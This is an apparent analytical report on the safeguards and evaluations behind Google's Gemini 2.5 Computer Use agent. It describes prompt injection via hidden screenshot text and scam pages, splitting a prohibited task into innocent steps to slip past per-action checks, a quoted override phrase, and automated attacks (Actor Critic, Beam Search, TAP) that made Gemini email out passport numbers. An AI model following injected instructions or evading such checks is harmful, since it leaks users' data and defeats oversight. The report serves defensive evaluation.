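| Per-step safety service | Each action the model proposes | Whether to allow it, require confirmation or block it | The developer's program acts, asks the user or stops | The classifier behind it, its error rates, whether it receives the page |
| Site blocking | Presumably web addresses | Whether the site is a known source of illegal or dangerous content | Google blocks access | The block list, its source, how the block takes effect |
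| Content filters | The model's output, possibly also its input | Whether the content is harmful | The filters block the output | Which filters, how strict they are, whether they cover text typed into forms |

### What the service knows about an action

A proposed click consists of an action name and two coordinates, which don't show whether the click would place an order or cancel it. To judge a click, the service also needs either the screenshot or the model's short description of its next action. Typing and navigation are easier to judge because the action includes the text or the web address.

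The CAPTCHA example in Google's documentation fits both possibilities. The explanation attached to the safety decision mentions the "I'm not a robot" checkbox, so the component that wrote it had information about the page. But the model had just mentioned the same checkbox in its own text, so the information could have come from there.

Both designs have a weakness. If the service reads the screenshot, it also receives any text an attacker has hidden there, which might mislead it. If it relies on the model's description and the model has been deceived by a false offer, the description will be false too. For instance, the model might describe a click on a scam survey as claiming the user's free phone.

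Google disclosed more about the agent in its own browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published two months after the card, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that approves or rejects each action Chrome's agent proposes. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly. Parker acknowledges that this leaves the critic with less context. When the critic rejects an action, the agent must make a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

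Chrome's critic checks whether an action serves the user's goal, while the system in the card checks actions against Google's policies. Filling in a survey breaks no obvious policy, so a policy check could let the free-phone scam through. A check against the user's goal could flag the survey, because the user asked to buy a phone. Google didn't disclose whether the per-step service also checks actions against the user's request.

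### When the service blocks something

In May 2026, Google's documentation listed only two verdicts, allowed and confirmation required, although the same page mentioned a "block" response that ends the loop. By October, Google had added "blocked" to the list and advised developers to have their programs halt or handle the interruption. Under that description, a block depends on the developer's code much as a confirmation does.

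Google's sample code doesn't handle blocked actions. Both versions check whether a safety decision is present, but not which one it is. If a blocked action arrived in the same form as one that needs confirmation, the May code would ask the user whether to proceed and run the action after a "yes". The October code would run it without asking. Google may well withhold blocked actions, which would make the bug harmless, but neither version of the documentation includes an example of a blocked response.

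Google doesn't run the browser, so its ability to block a site may depend on how the model gets there. The model's "navigate" action contains the web address, so Google could refuse the action before the browser loads the page. If the model clicks a link instead, Google learns the address when the developer's program reports it with the next screenshot. By then the browser has probably loaded the page, and Google can only stop the actions that follow.

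Google already had a list it could have used, from Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites. In June 2025 Google said that Gemini's defences included detection of suspicious links based on Safe Browsing, but Google DeepMind did not mention it in the card. Even a very good list would do little against prompt injection, since an attacker can plant instructions on a reputable site. Parker's examples were user reviews and third-party content embedded in a page.

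The model card describes the content filters more vaguely than the other two safeguards. Their heading is "Guardrails to screen inputs and outputs", but the text below it mentions blocking only for outputs. It adds that the API "uses Gemini's LLM, with system Instructions" to guide the model's behaviour. That could mean that a second Gemini model supervises the first, or just that Google gives the model standing instructions. A filter of this kind could catch a threat that the model types into a message box, but it would have no text to check when the model clicks.

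### Harm spread over several steps

A check on single actions can miss harm that comes from a combination of them. Opening a customer's record and typing a phone number into a web form are both ordinary office work, but an agent that does one after the other may have leaked the customer's number. The check can miss spam for the same reason, since each of five hundred messages to strangers is harmless by itself. Somebody who knows how the check works can also split a prohibited task into steps that each look innocent.

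To catch such cases, the checker needs a record of what the agent has already done and read. Developers send a history of recent actions with each request, so Google had some of this information, but it didn't disclose whether the per-step service used it. Using more history makes the check slower and may require the checker to process more text from untrusted pages.

Another approach limits what an agent can reach during a task, so that nobody has to recognise a leak as it happens. Parker described a design in which Chrome keeps two sets of sites for each session. The agent can read pages from one set but can click and type only on sites in the other, so information can flow only to sites relevant to the task. Chrome's first version was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Google's documentation for the computer use API describes no equivalent, though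 developers can build a crude one by restricting the agent to a few sites.

### What developers had to do themselves

In its May 2026 documentation, Google recommended several precautions besides user confirmation:

- run the agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment), such as a virtual machine, a container or a browser profile with limited permissions
- sanitise user-written text in prompts
- use content safety tools to check what goes into and comes out of the agent
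- restrict sites and actions with a blocklist or, better, an allowlist
- log prompts, screenshots, proposed actions, safety responses and the actions that the program carried out
- start each task from a known, clean state if possible

Google wrote that developers "can" take these measures. In June 2026, Google Cloud told business customers that they "should" take them, but its list leaves out the content safety tools and the clean starting state. On both lists, user confirmation is the only precaution described with the word "must".

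The sandbox does the most to protect the developer's computer, because damage from a malicious download should stay inside the virtual machine. But it doesn't protect accounts. An agent logged in to a bank from inside a container can still send money, so the suggestion to use a browser profile with limited permissions is valuable. Google's basic sample starts a browser directly on the developer's machine, with a comment recommending a sandbox in production. By October 2026, Google was also pointing developers to a ready-made sandbox in its reference code.

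Sanitising prompts is of limited use because it applies to text that users write, while a prompt injection on a web page reaches the model through the screenshot. Google fairly described sanitisation as a helpful layer that could not replace a secure environment.

An allowlist is probably the best protection against scams, since it keeps the agent off sites the developer hasn't approved. The October sample code opens whatever address the model supplies. Removing the model's "navigate" action isn't enough to enforce an allowlist, because the model can still click on links, so the restriction has to sit in the browser or the network. An allowlist also doesn't block malicious content on approved sites, such as a review on a shop's page.

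Logs matter after an incident, though they don't prevent one. Google receives only what the developer's program reports, so the developer's log may be the only full record of what happened in the browser. The log also holds private information, because it contains a screenshot of every page the agent visited, but Google's advice doesn't cover how to protect it.

Google recommended a clean starting state to avoid confusing the model, and a clean state also improves security. If an earlier task left the browser logged in to an email account, a malicious page in the next task could try to direct the agent there.

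A developer who took none of these precautions would still have Google's automatic checks, any confirmations the service required, and the model's own training, but several risks would remain. A hidden instruction could lead to an action that the service classifies as ordinary, and only the model's training could prevent it. The agent could visit a new scam site until Google learned of it. Nothing would confine the agent to the accounts its task required, or keep a harmful download away from the developer's files. After a mistake, the developer might be unable to tell the user which form the agent had filled in.

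Google DeepMind also expected developers to test their own systems before launch. Without error rates for the safety service, they would not have known how much of that testing Google had already done.

### Prompt injection after the card

The card lists no safeguard designed specifically to detect prompt injection. In the launch post, Google DeepMind said in general terms that it had trained safety features into the model to address its three key risks, one of which was prompt injection. The base model probably helped too, because Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in May about building defences against such attacks into Gemini.

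By December 2025 Google had a dedicated prompt injection classifier in Chrome. According to Parker, it checks every page the agent sees while the agent is deciding what to do, and stops actions based on content it classifies as an attack. Parker admitted that the classifier cannot flag everything.

When Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026, Quiros announced "targeted adversarial training", which means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Quiros claimed only that this would mitigate "some" of the risk. Google also gave developers using the API an optional detector that stops a task when it identifies a prompt injection. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API docs updates* (2026) records that the detector entered the documentation on 24 June and that Google removed references to the 2.5 model from the section on prompt injection the next day. Google's documentation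 offers the detector only for newer models, so users of the 2.5 model apparently never got it.

The detector scans the screenshot that the developer's program sends and blocks execution if it finds hidden instructions. According to Google, developers still had to switch it on in October 2026. Most of the longer code samples from that month turn it on, but the short example at the top of the page doesn't, so a developer who starts from that example has no detector.

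Google did not say why the detector is off by default. It may be because of false alarms, since people would be annoyed if the detector halted an agent whenever a news article quoted "Ignore previous commands". Extra delay or cost could also be reasons. Google published neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate, so it is hard for developers to decide whether to turn the detector on.

### The missing results

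The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* objected that no published research or red-team results supported Google's claims about adversarial training. The article also described both new safeguards as opt-in. The detector is, but the confirmation categories in Google's later documentation are built in and stay on unless developers turn them off.

The objection about evidence is well supported. Quiros gave no figures. VentureBeat compared what four AI developers had disclosed about prompt injection and also found no published attack success rate for Google's Gemini 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) is the model's card, published about a month before the computer use launch. It includes a score for how well the model operates a computer, but none for how well it resists attacks while doing so.

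Google may still have had results. Parker wrote that Chrome's security team builds malicious test sites automatically and uses the attack success rate to judge each change to the agent's defences. Google could therefore measure attack success against a similar agent six months before the Gemini 3.5 Flash announcement. It would be surprising if Google DeepMind had trained a model against prompt injection without measuring whether the training worked.

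Google doesn't appear to have replied to The Next Web. Its closest thing to an answer came in September, when *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claimed "a significant leap in prompt injection robustness as measured by Gray Swan", a company that tests AI models by attacking them. An outside measurement is better evidence than an unsupported claim about training. But the text of the announcement gives no number, and a large improvement could start from a very poor score. The claim also covers prompt injection in general, with no separate result for computer use.

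Google DeepMind's model cards for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (July 2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) both report changes in content safety, tone and needless refusals, but neither reports a result for prompt injection.

Google's longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has sections on safety training and on safeguards that operate while the model runs. It covers a newer model, so it is at best indirect evidence about the training Google announced for Gemini 3.5 Flash in June.

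## The capability results the card reported

The only figures in the model card are capability scores, meaning the share of test tasks that an agent completes. Google DeepMind reported its model's scores on three benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and listed rivals' scores on a fourth:

- Online-Mind2Web, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, such as finding boys' infant pyjamas for under $40.
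- WebVoyager, from the paper *WebVoyager* (2024), tests whether an agent can carry out a request from start to finish on one of 15 popular live websites.
- AndroidWorld, from *AndroidWorld* (2024), tests agents in real phone apps and scores them automatically. *SE-GA* (2026), a later paper on agents with memory, gives its size as 116 tasks in 20 apps.
- OSWorld, from *OSWorld* (2024), has 369 tasks on desktop computers, some of which involve moving between applications.

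These are the scores as they stood in October 2025:

| Benchmark | Source of the score | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's computer-use model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Official leaderboard | 69.0% | Not given | Not given | 61.3% (Operator) |
| Online-Mind2Web | Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager | "Official Leaderboard" | 88.9% | Not given | Not given | 87.0% |
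| WebVoyager | Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
| AndroidWorld | Google DeepMind | 69.7% | 56.0% | 62.1% | No access to the model |
| OSWorld | Each developer | Not supported | 61.4% | 42.2% | 38.1% |

Google's model led on every benchmark it was tested on. Scores have risen a lot since then. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* listed the best agent at 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web in August 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of long desktop tasks, though Powerdrill describes that figure as a partial score.

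### How Google ran the tests

For Online-Mind2Web, the model had one attempt at each task. Three people then independently examined its steps and final answer and judged whether it had followed all the instructions and completed the task correctly. Google DeepMind used the majority verdict and had the benchmark's organisers validate the results.

Google also removed two of the model's ready-made actions, searching the web and going straight to a web address, and deleted the sentences about them from the model's standing instructions. This follows the benchmark's rules. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which maintains the leaderboard, requires agents to start from a specified website because one that starts from Google Search might find another site where the task is easier.

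Some of WebVoyager's 643 tasks had become impossible because they asked for flights on a day in February 2024, or for the price of a purple iPhone that was no longer listed. Google moved the dates into the future and dropped the tasks that were still impossible, which left 559. The card attributes the model's 88.9% score on these tasks to an "Official Leaderboard", but Google's evaluation note describes the result as self-reported.

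WebVoyager is also the easier of the two web benchmarks. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that ran a Google search, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks, compared with 22 of 100 on Online-Mind2Web.

On AndroidWorld, the models operated emulated Pixel 6 phones from screenshots alone. Google removed the browser actions that don't work on a phone from its own model's list of actions. For the Claude models, it instead added an instruction not to use eleven of their tools. A Claude model that tried one of those tools anyway would probably have wasted a step, which may explain part of Google's lead. Google deserves credit for publishing enough detail to reveal this difference.

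The score also depends on the judge. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a vendor's copy of the rankings, lists Google's model at 57.3% with an automatic judge and 69.0% with human judges. That difference is larger than the model's lead over Operator.

### Why Browserbase's scores were lower

Browserbase tested all the models on the same tasks and websites on the same day. Its *Training & evaluating browser agents* gives a limit of 50 steps per task for Online-Mind2Web and 75 for WebVoyager. Google ran its own web tests on browsers from another company, Anchor, and its note mentions no step limit.

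Browserbase's Online-Mind2Web score was 3.3 points lower than the official one, a gap small enough to be chance. The card gives no error margins, but if each of the 300 tasks is treated as an independent trial, the standard error of a 69% score is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 300), or about 2.7 points. A repeat of the test could easily differ by three or four points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because an agent that struggles with one website's date picker will fail several tasks for the same reason. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field for ignoring such links between tasks and for reporting single scores without error margins.

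The nine-point gap on WebVoyager is too large to be likely due to chance, and the choice of tasks is a more likely cause. Google's model completed about 497 of the 559 tasks that Google kept. If the 84 dropped tasks had counted as failures, the model would have scored 77% (497 out of 643), below Browserbase's 79.9%. Task selection could therefore account for the whole gap, but this calculation doesn't prove that it did, because Browserbase may also have removed or edited some tasks.

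OpenAI's model scored 17 points lower on Online-Mind2Web and 26 points lower on WebVoyager in Browserbase's tests than in its official results. The step limits may have contributed. Xue and colleagues found that Operator explored websites at length, often producing more than 100 screenshots in a run, so a limit of 50 steps would have cut some of its attempts short. Also, the official Online-Mind2Web score was for Operator, a finished product, while Browserbase tested the model OpenAI offers through its API.

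Browserbase's figures are better for comparing models, since Google warned that self-reported WebVoyager results are difficult to compare. But Browserbase's figures still depend on the set-up. In its Online-Mind2Web test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored six points below the older Sonnet 4, although Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 scored 19 points higher on OSWorld.

In the launch post, Google DeepMind described a chart of Browserbase's Online-Mind2Web results as showing accuracy above 70%, but the card gives 65.7% for what appears to be the same test. Google did not explain the difference.

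### Browserbase's stake in the results

Browserbase was not a neutral tester. It described itself as Google DeepMind's partner in training, evaluating and deploying the new Gemini models, and Google sent developers to a demo that Browserbase hosted. Browserbase also sells this kind of testing, and its sales page, *Evaluate your computer use models on trusted benchmarks*, promotes the service by citing its work for Google DeepMind.

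None of this means that Browserbase favoured Google's model, which scored lower in Browserbase's tests than in Google's own. But Google trained the model partly in Browserbase's browsers, and Browserbase then tested it in them, which may have given it an advantage over its rivals. The browsers also handle some tasks themselves, such as solving the CAPTCHA that Willison encountered on launch day.

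Browserbase published the scores and step-by-step records of 3,772 evaluations, all checked by people, so readers can examine them for bias. Google did not offer such records for its own runs.

A percentage score is hard to interpret without knowing the test behind it. In June 2026, a table from Stagehand, Browserbase's agent framework, listed Google's model at 42.9%, near the bottom of eleven models. This doesn't necessarily mean the model had become worse. Nine of the eleven scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 42, so the test was probably far smaller than the 300-task benchmark.

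### What a failed task says about safety

The model scored 69.0%, failing about 31 tasks in every 100. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, which reproduces the leaderboard, lists the model's scores as 77.1% on easy tasks, 71.3% on medium and 55.4% on hard. Those percentages correspond to 93 failures, with 19 on easy tasks, 41 on medium and 33 on hard.

The card counts each failed task the same way, regardless of how the failure affected the user. A failure could be harmless, such as giving up on a page that won't load. It could also be reporting a wrong price, which the user may not notice, or booking a non-refundable flight for the wrong day, which the user can't reverse.

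Take two imaginary agents with the same score:

| Outcome in 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 69 | 69 |
| Stopped without doing harm | 24 | 8 |
| Gave a wrong answer | 7 | 17 |
| Made an irreversible error | 0 | 6 |

Both agents would appear on a leaderboard at 69.0%, but Agent B should not be given access to a bank account. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, in the month the card came out. They pointed out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In records of agents' runs, they found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. According to its *Online Mind2Web* page, the team has since paused adding new models to its leaderboard and is working on measuring reliability.

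Google's model was probably much closer to Agent A here, because the test offered few chances to do harm. Most of the sample tasks that Xue and colleagues published involve finding or filtering information, such as looking up a baggage allowance or sorting used cars by price. In one failure, Operator searched for cars from 2001 to 2012 when the user wanted 2004 to 2012, which made the list of results too long. A similar mistake in a hotel booking could make the user pay for several extra nights.

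The benchmark also excluded websites with strong bot protection, and Google had disabled the model's search and navigation actions. The agent therefore worked mainly on well-known sites and had fewer ways to reach a scam page than it would in a developer's product. A low rate of harm under these conditions would be weak evidence of safety in the transactions that the card lists among the model's intended uses.

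Published analyses of failures don't provide this information, because they sort errors by the kind of mistake rather than by the damage. Xue and colleagues attributed 57.7% of Operator's errors to filters and sorting, and 19.6% to navigation. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, either because the scoring rejected a valid solution or because the task was broken. At that rate, about five of the 31 failures would have been misjudged, although Google's human judges probably made fewer such mistakes than the scripts that often score benchmarks.

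### Harm in completed tasks

The 31 failures don't set an upper limit on harm either, because an agent can do damage while reaching a correct result. It might find the cheapest monitor, as asked, but sign the user up for marketing emails while closing a pop-up. A judge checking the answer could reasonably pass that run.

Checks on the final result miss other faults too. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals in desktop tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which checks the final state. A missed intermediate goal needn't harm anyone, but the lower score suggests that some runs that ended correctly went wrong earlier.

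D'Oro and colleagues found a more extreme case. They recorded an AI model's successful runs on OSWorld and had a small script replay the clicks and keystrokes without reading the screen. The script scored 71.1%, and the model scored 70.6%. This works only where every test starts from an identical screen, so it would be much less effective on live websites. The result still raises a safety concern, because a script that doesn't read the screen would click through any warning on it.

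Confirmation requests also make the scores harder to interpret. Google's evaluation note doesn't mention what the testers did when the safety service required a user's approval. If the test program stopped there, the run would have counted as a failure even though the safeguard had worked. If the program approved every request, some successful runs may include actions that a real user would have refused. The phone instructions required the model to save its changes unless told otherwise, and didn't mention asking first.

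### The missing count

To produce evidence about harm from ordinary use, the card's second category of risk, Google would have needed one more count from the same kind of test:

irreversible error rate = runs with a harmful action that the user did not ask for and could not undo ÷ runs in which such an action was possible

The numerator has to include runs that judges marked as successful. Look-up tasks have to be left out of the denominator because an agent that only reads about baggage allowances has no chance to buy the wrong ticket, and including such tasks would make agents look safer than they are.

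The number of suitable tasks matters as much as the measured error rate. If an agent makes no irreversible errors in a set of tasks, its true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of tasks, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30 clean runs, an agent could therefore still make an error in one purchase out of ten, and lowering that limit to one in a hundred takes about 300 clean runs. Google would probably have had to write new tasks that end in a payment, a message or a changed record, and run them on test accounts.

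Google could also have run those tasks with the safety service on and off. The difference in results would have let developers estimate how many serious mistakes the service catches, including how often it asks for confirmation before one.

Three people were already examining the steps of every web run, so Google could have asked them, with little extra work, whether the agent had done anything that the user would want to undo and couldn't. Google may have asked testers something similar in its unpublished safety work. An outside researcher could still count such actions in the Browserbase tests from the published records, though the agent probably had little opportunity to do damage in most of those runs.

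## The safety evaluations borrowed from Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's capability tests didn't count harmful actions, but the company had other safety results. In the model card, Google DeepMind says it built the Computer Use model from Gemini 2.5 Pro and therefore relied on the "Ethics & Safety evaluations reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro". The card doesn't specify which evaluations these were, but it links to Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card and the technical report on the series, both of which contain safety results.

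Reusing a base model's results saves work and is often reasonable, but only if the old tests measured the right things and the extra training didn't change the results much. Gemini 2.5 Pro's tests mostly covered what a chatbot writes, but the Computer Use model was built to take actions such as clicking.

### The results "listed below"

Google DeepMind wrote in the card that results for some of its internal safety evaluations "are listed below", but no results follow. The next lines introduce the three risk categories, and the safeguards come after them. It is unlikely that the results are in a table inserted as an image, which wouldn't appear in the card's text, because prose seems to fill most of that page.

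The wording is probably left over from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which contains almost the same sentence, followed by a table of scores. The adapted version also contains an editing slip, "based onoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro". A more generous reading is that the sentence introduces results "and their respective risks and mitigations", and the new card does list risks and mitigations. Readers who want numbers have to look for them in documents about the base model.

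### The two cards compared

The Gemini 2.5 Pro preview card dates from 9 May 2025 and covers the March and May versions. Google built the Computer Use model from the June version, and Google DeepMind's index lists the Pro card's last update as 27 June. The comparison below uses the May card, so the final card may differ in places.

| Item | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, October 2025 |
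|---|---|---|
| Safety score table | Five automated tests for each of two versions | None |
| Content policies | Six kinds of prohibited content | Links to Google's policies, and a short list of harmful content under the third risk |
| Assurance results | Low violation rates, safer than Gemini 1.5 | Describes the evaluations but gives no findings |
| Automated red teaming | Listed as a method | Not listed |
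| Governance body | Responsibility and Safety Council, which made release decisions | Unnamed "Ethics & Safety Reviews" before release |
| Known safety limitations | Needless refusals and a "preachy" tone | Mentioned, with no list apart from the three risks |
| Frontier safety results | Results in four areas | No assessment |
| Risks of acting on a screen | None | Three categories, with safeguards |

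As plain text, the Computer Use card is about 10,000 characters long and the May card about 43,000. That exaggerates the difference in ordinary safety content, because more than half of the May card's 17 pages are about frontier safety. The May card's ethics and safety section takes up less than three pages, compared with nearly two in the newer card, which reports no safety results.

The newer card omits automated red teaming, which the May card and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), for a smaller model in the same series, both list. An editor must have removed the line from the template or started from a version without it. The omission may mean little, since Google DeepMind introduced its list of methods with "included, but were not limited to". The newer card also omits the reference to the Responsibility and Safety Council, Google DeepMind's internal governance body.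 The council may well have approved the release, but readers can't tell from the card who did.

The May card's two known limitations, needless refusals and a preachy tone, are about conversation. Refusals also matter for a browser agent, which might abandon a harmless booking halfway, but tone hardly matters when the model is filling in a form. The newer card is much better on this point because it discusses purchases, wrong clicks and hostile pages, which the May card doesn't cover.

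### What the borrowed tests measured

Google's content policies for Gemini prohibit six kinds of output: child sexual abuse and exploitation, hate speech, dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. In the main safety tests, an automated grader judges whether the model's answers break these policies. One test uses English text, another uses several languages, and a third asks about images. Two other scores measure the tone of refusals and how well the model follows instructions while remaining safe.

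Google published all five results as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Negative numbers are improvements in the first three rows below, and positive numbers are improvements in the last two. The final column comes from the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, which covers the generally available models.

| Automated test | March 2025 version | May 2025 version | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
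| Violations in English text | −7.0 | −8.6 | −0.9 |
| Violations in several languages | −2.14 | −1.87 | −3.5 |
| Violations in answers about images | −0.8 | −2.8 | +1.8 |
| Tone | +5.7 | +7.9 | +18.4 |
| Following instructions | +4.3 | +10.9 | +14.8 |

The May card gives these changes in percentage points, and the report appears to do the same. Neither document gives the starting rate, so a fall of 8.6 points could mean policy violations fell from 10% of answers to 1.4%, or from 50% to 41.4%. The table shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro generally did better than its predecessor, but not how often it violated the policies.

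The image row is the closest to computer use, because a screenshot is an image. It is also the only row in which the technical report shows Gemini 2.5 Pro doing worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had changed its two text tests before the report and warned readers not to compare their results with those in older cards. The warning doesn't cover the image test, so the move from −2.8 to +1.8 may reflect a real decline between the May and June versions. Any decline wasn't necessarily serious, since Google reported no egregious violations in that test, and most of the flagged answers its staff reviewed were false alarms or minor. The remaining problems came almost entirely from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, often for creative work such as historical fiction.

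Even a perfect score on the image test would be weak evidence that the model's clicks are safe. In that test, the model receives a picture, and the grader checks its written answer for prohibited words. If a browser agent receives a screenshot of a checkout page and buys the wrong ticket, a content grader would find no text to flag.

Google also used Gemini models to attack Gemini in automated red teaming. One set of models writes prompts in ordinary language, other models judge the replies, and the attackers use those judgements to improve. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the policy on dangerous content in 24.3% of these exchanges, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are actual rates, so they are more informative than the changes in the table, but ordinary users would see far fewer failures because the attackers were looking for them. The results cover dangerous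 content and unhelpful answers. The same method could test whether an attacker can get an agent to send money, but the report describes no such test.

One borrowed result addresses only part of the card's third risk, the release of sensitive information. Google took more than 700,000 documents from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens (word fragments) from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no personal information in the text that Gemini 2.x models had memorised. That is reassuring about the people in the training data, but the test doesn't cover information the model reads on the screen, such as a customer's phone number, which a browser agent is more likely to leak.

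### The email attacks

The technical report includes one test of harmful actions, which is the most relevant of the borrowed results. Google gave Gemini two functions, one for summarising a user's latest emails and one for sending emails. An attacker sends the user a message that contains hidden instructions, which Gemini reads when the user asks for a summary. The attack succeeds if Gemini then emails private information from the conversation to the attacker.

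The conversations were synthetic, and the private information consisted of made-up passport numbers. Google wrote the malicious instructions with three automated methods:

- In Actor Critic, an attacking model proposes a text, learns from the target model how probable success is, and revises the text until it works.
- Beam Search starts with a blunt request to send the information, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that make success more probable.
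- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries out scenarios such as role play, and sees only the target's written replies.

Google then ran the attacks on 500 new conversations and reported the success rate of the best text from each method. The Gemini 1.5 Pro figures below are calculated from the decreases Google reported.

| Attack | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
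| Actor Critic | 98.2% | 61.4% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search | 99.4% | 63.8% | 4.2% |
| TAP | 87.8% | 30.8% | 53.6% |

Google credited the improvement to adversarial training against prompt injection. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) had already described Gemini 2.5 as the company's "most secure model family to date". The table supports that claim, but earlier models had set a low standard, and the best Beam Search text still extracted the passport number from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 319 of 500 conversations.

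*Gemini 2.5 Pro from 0506 to 0605*, a review on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, called the news "quite poor" and argued that even the 4.2% rate would be too high for a model that reads people's inboxes. This is right if an attacker can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. But the rates are for the best attack text each method found, so an ordinary scammer's first attempt would probably do worse. Actor Critic and Beam Search also use probability scores from the target model, while TAP needs only written replies, which anyone with access to the model can collect. TAP's 30.8% is therefore perhaps the most realistic of the three figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

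### How close email is to a browser

The email test resembles an attack on a browser agent in the most important ways. A third party writes the malicious text, the user asks for something harmless, and the model has to read the text to do its job. The model then does the harm through a function call, which is also how the Computer Use model clicks and types. The attacker doesn't know the conversation in advance, just as someone who hides instructions in a product review doesn't know which shopper's agent will read it.

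In the email test, though, the instructions reach the model as text, while a browser agent sees them as pixels in a screenshot, where an attacker can use tiny letters, faint colours or a fake dialog box. The random strings from Beam Search might lose much of their effect in a picture, because the model would have to read every character correctly. TAP's role-play stories would probably lose less, since they depend on meaning. The email results don't show whether screenshots make the model safer or more vulnerable overall.

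A browser agent also has more ways and more time to do damage. The email model could summarise or send emails, whereas the Computer Use model has thirteen ready-made actions and may load dozens of pages during one task, any of which could contain an attack. It could leak a passport number by typing it into a search box, which looks much more ordinary than emailing it to a stranger.

The email test measured only whether Gemini followed the malicious instructions, and no user was asked to approve the message. The Computer Use system treats sending a message as a high-stakes action, so it should ask the user for approval first. If the safety service recognised the action and the user read the request, a 30.8% attack success rate against the model would mean a lower rate of actual leaks. Google published nothing that would help estimate how much lower.

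### From base model to browser agent

For harmful writing, Google's inference from the base model is fairly strong. The Computer Use model has the same architecture and training data, and it probably kept most of what Gemini 2.5 Pro had learned about hate speech or dangerous instructions after some extra training on using interfaces. Google's content filters are separate from the model, so further training wouldn't weaken them. The card also describes human red teaming, and automated and human evaluations "throughout and after the model's training". If those tests had revealed a severe drop in content safety, Google would presumably have fixed it before release.

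Google's later model cards roughly show how much content safety changes when the company builds one model from another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes a model based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and gives the change in each score between them. The cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* do the same. Negative numbers again mean fewer violations.

| New model | Its base model | English text | Several languages | Images |
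|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 |

Most of the changes are small, which supports the inference. But they go in both directions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's results outside English worsened by about as much as Gemini 3.6 Flash's had improved. Google could learn this only by testing again, not from the base model's results. The comparison is also imperfect because these are general models, and a model trained mainly to control browsers might change more, or in other ways.

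Content safety can worsen between two versions of the same model. In its Gemini 2.5 Flash model card, Google DeepMind compared the April 2025 preview and the final version with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Violations in English text were 4.1 points higher in the preview and 8.7 points higher in the final version. Image violations were 9.6 points higher in the preview and 12.9 points higher in the final version. Google described the text and image violations as not egregious, and noted that it had trained Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions better and refuse less.

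That trade-off could matter for computer use. Training a model to finish browser tasks probably rewards it for carrying on, which may also make it refuse less often. The safety training that Google DeepMind mentioned in its launch post should have the opposite effect. Without scores for the finished model, nobody outside Google can tell which effect was stronger. Google also wanted the safety training to make the model behave differently from Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance by asking before a purchase, so the borrowed results may make the new model look less safe than it was.

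### Refusing in chat and acting in a browser

The inference is much weaker for actions. A model that has learned to refuse when somebody asks how to commit fraud can still submit a fraudulent form, because the form looks so different from the request.

Google's results for Gemini 2.5 suggest that a model's content score is a poor predictor of its actions. In automated red teaming, Flash broke the dangerous-content policy in 26.9% of exchanges and Pro in 24.3%, so the two models look almost equally safe by that measure. But in the email test, Beam Search succeeded against Flash 4.2% of the time and against Pro 63.8% of the time, about a fifteenfold difference.

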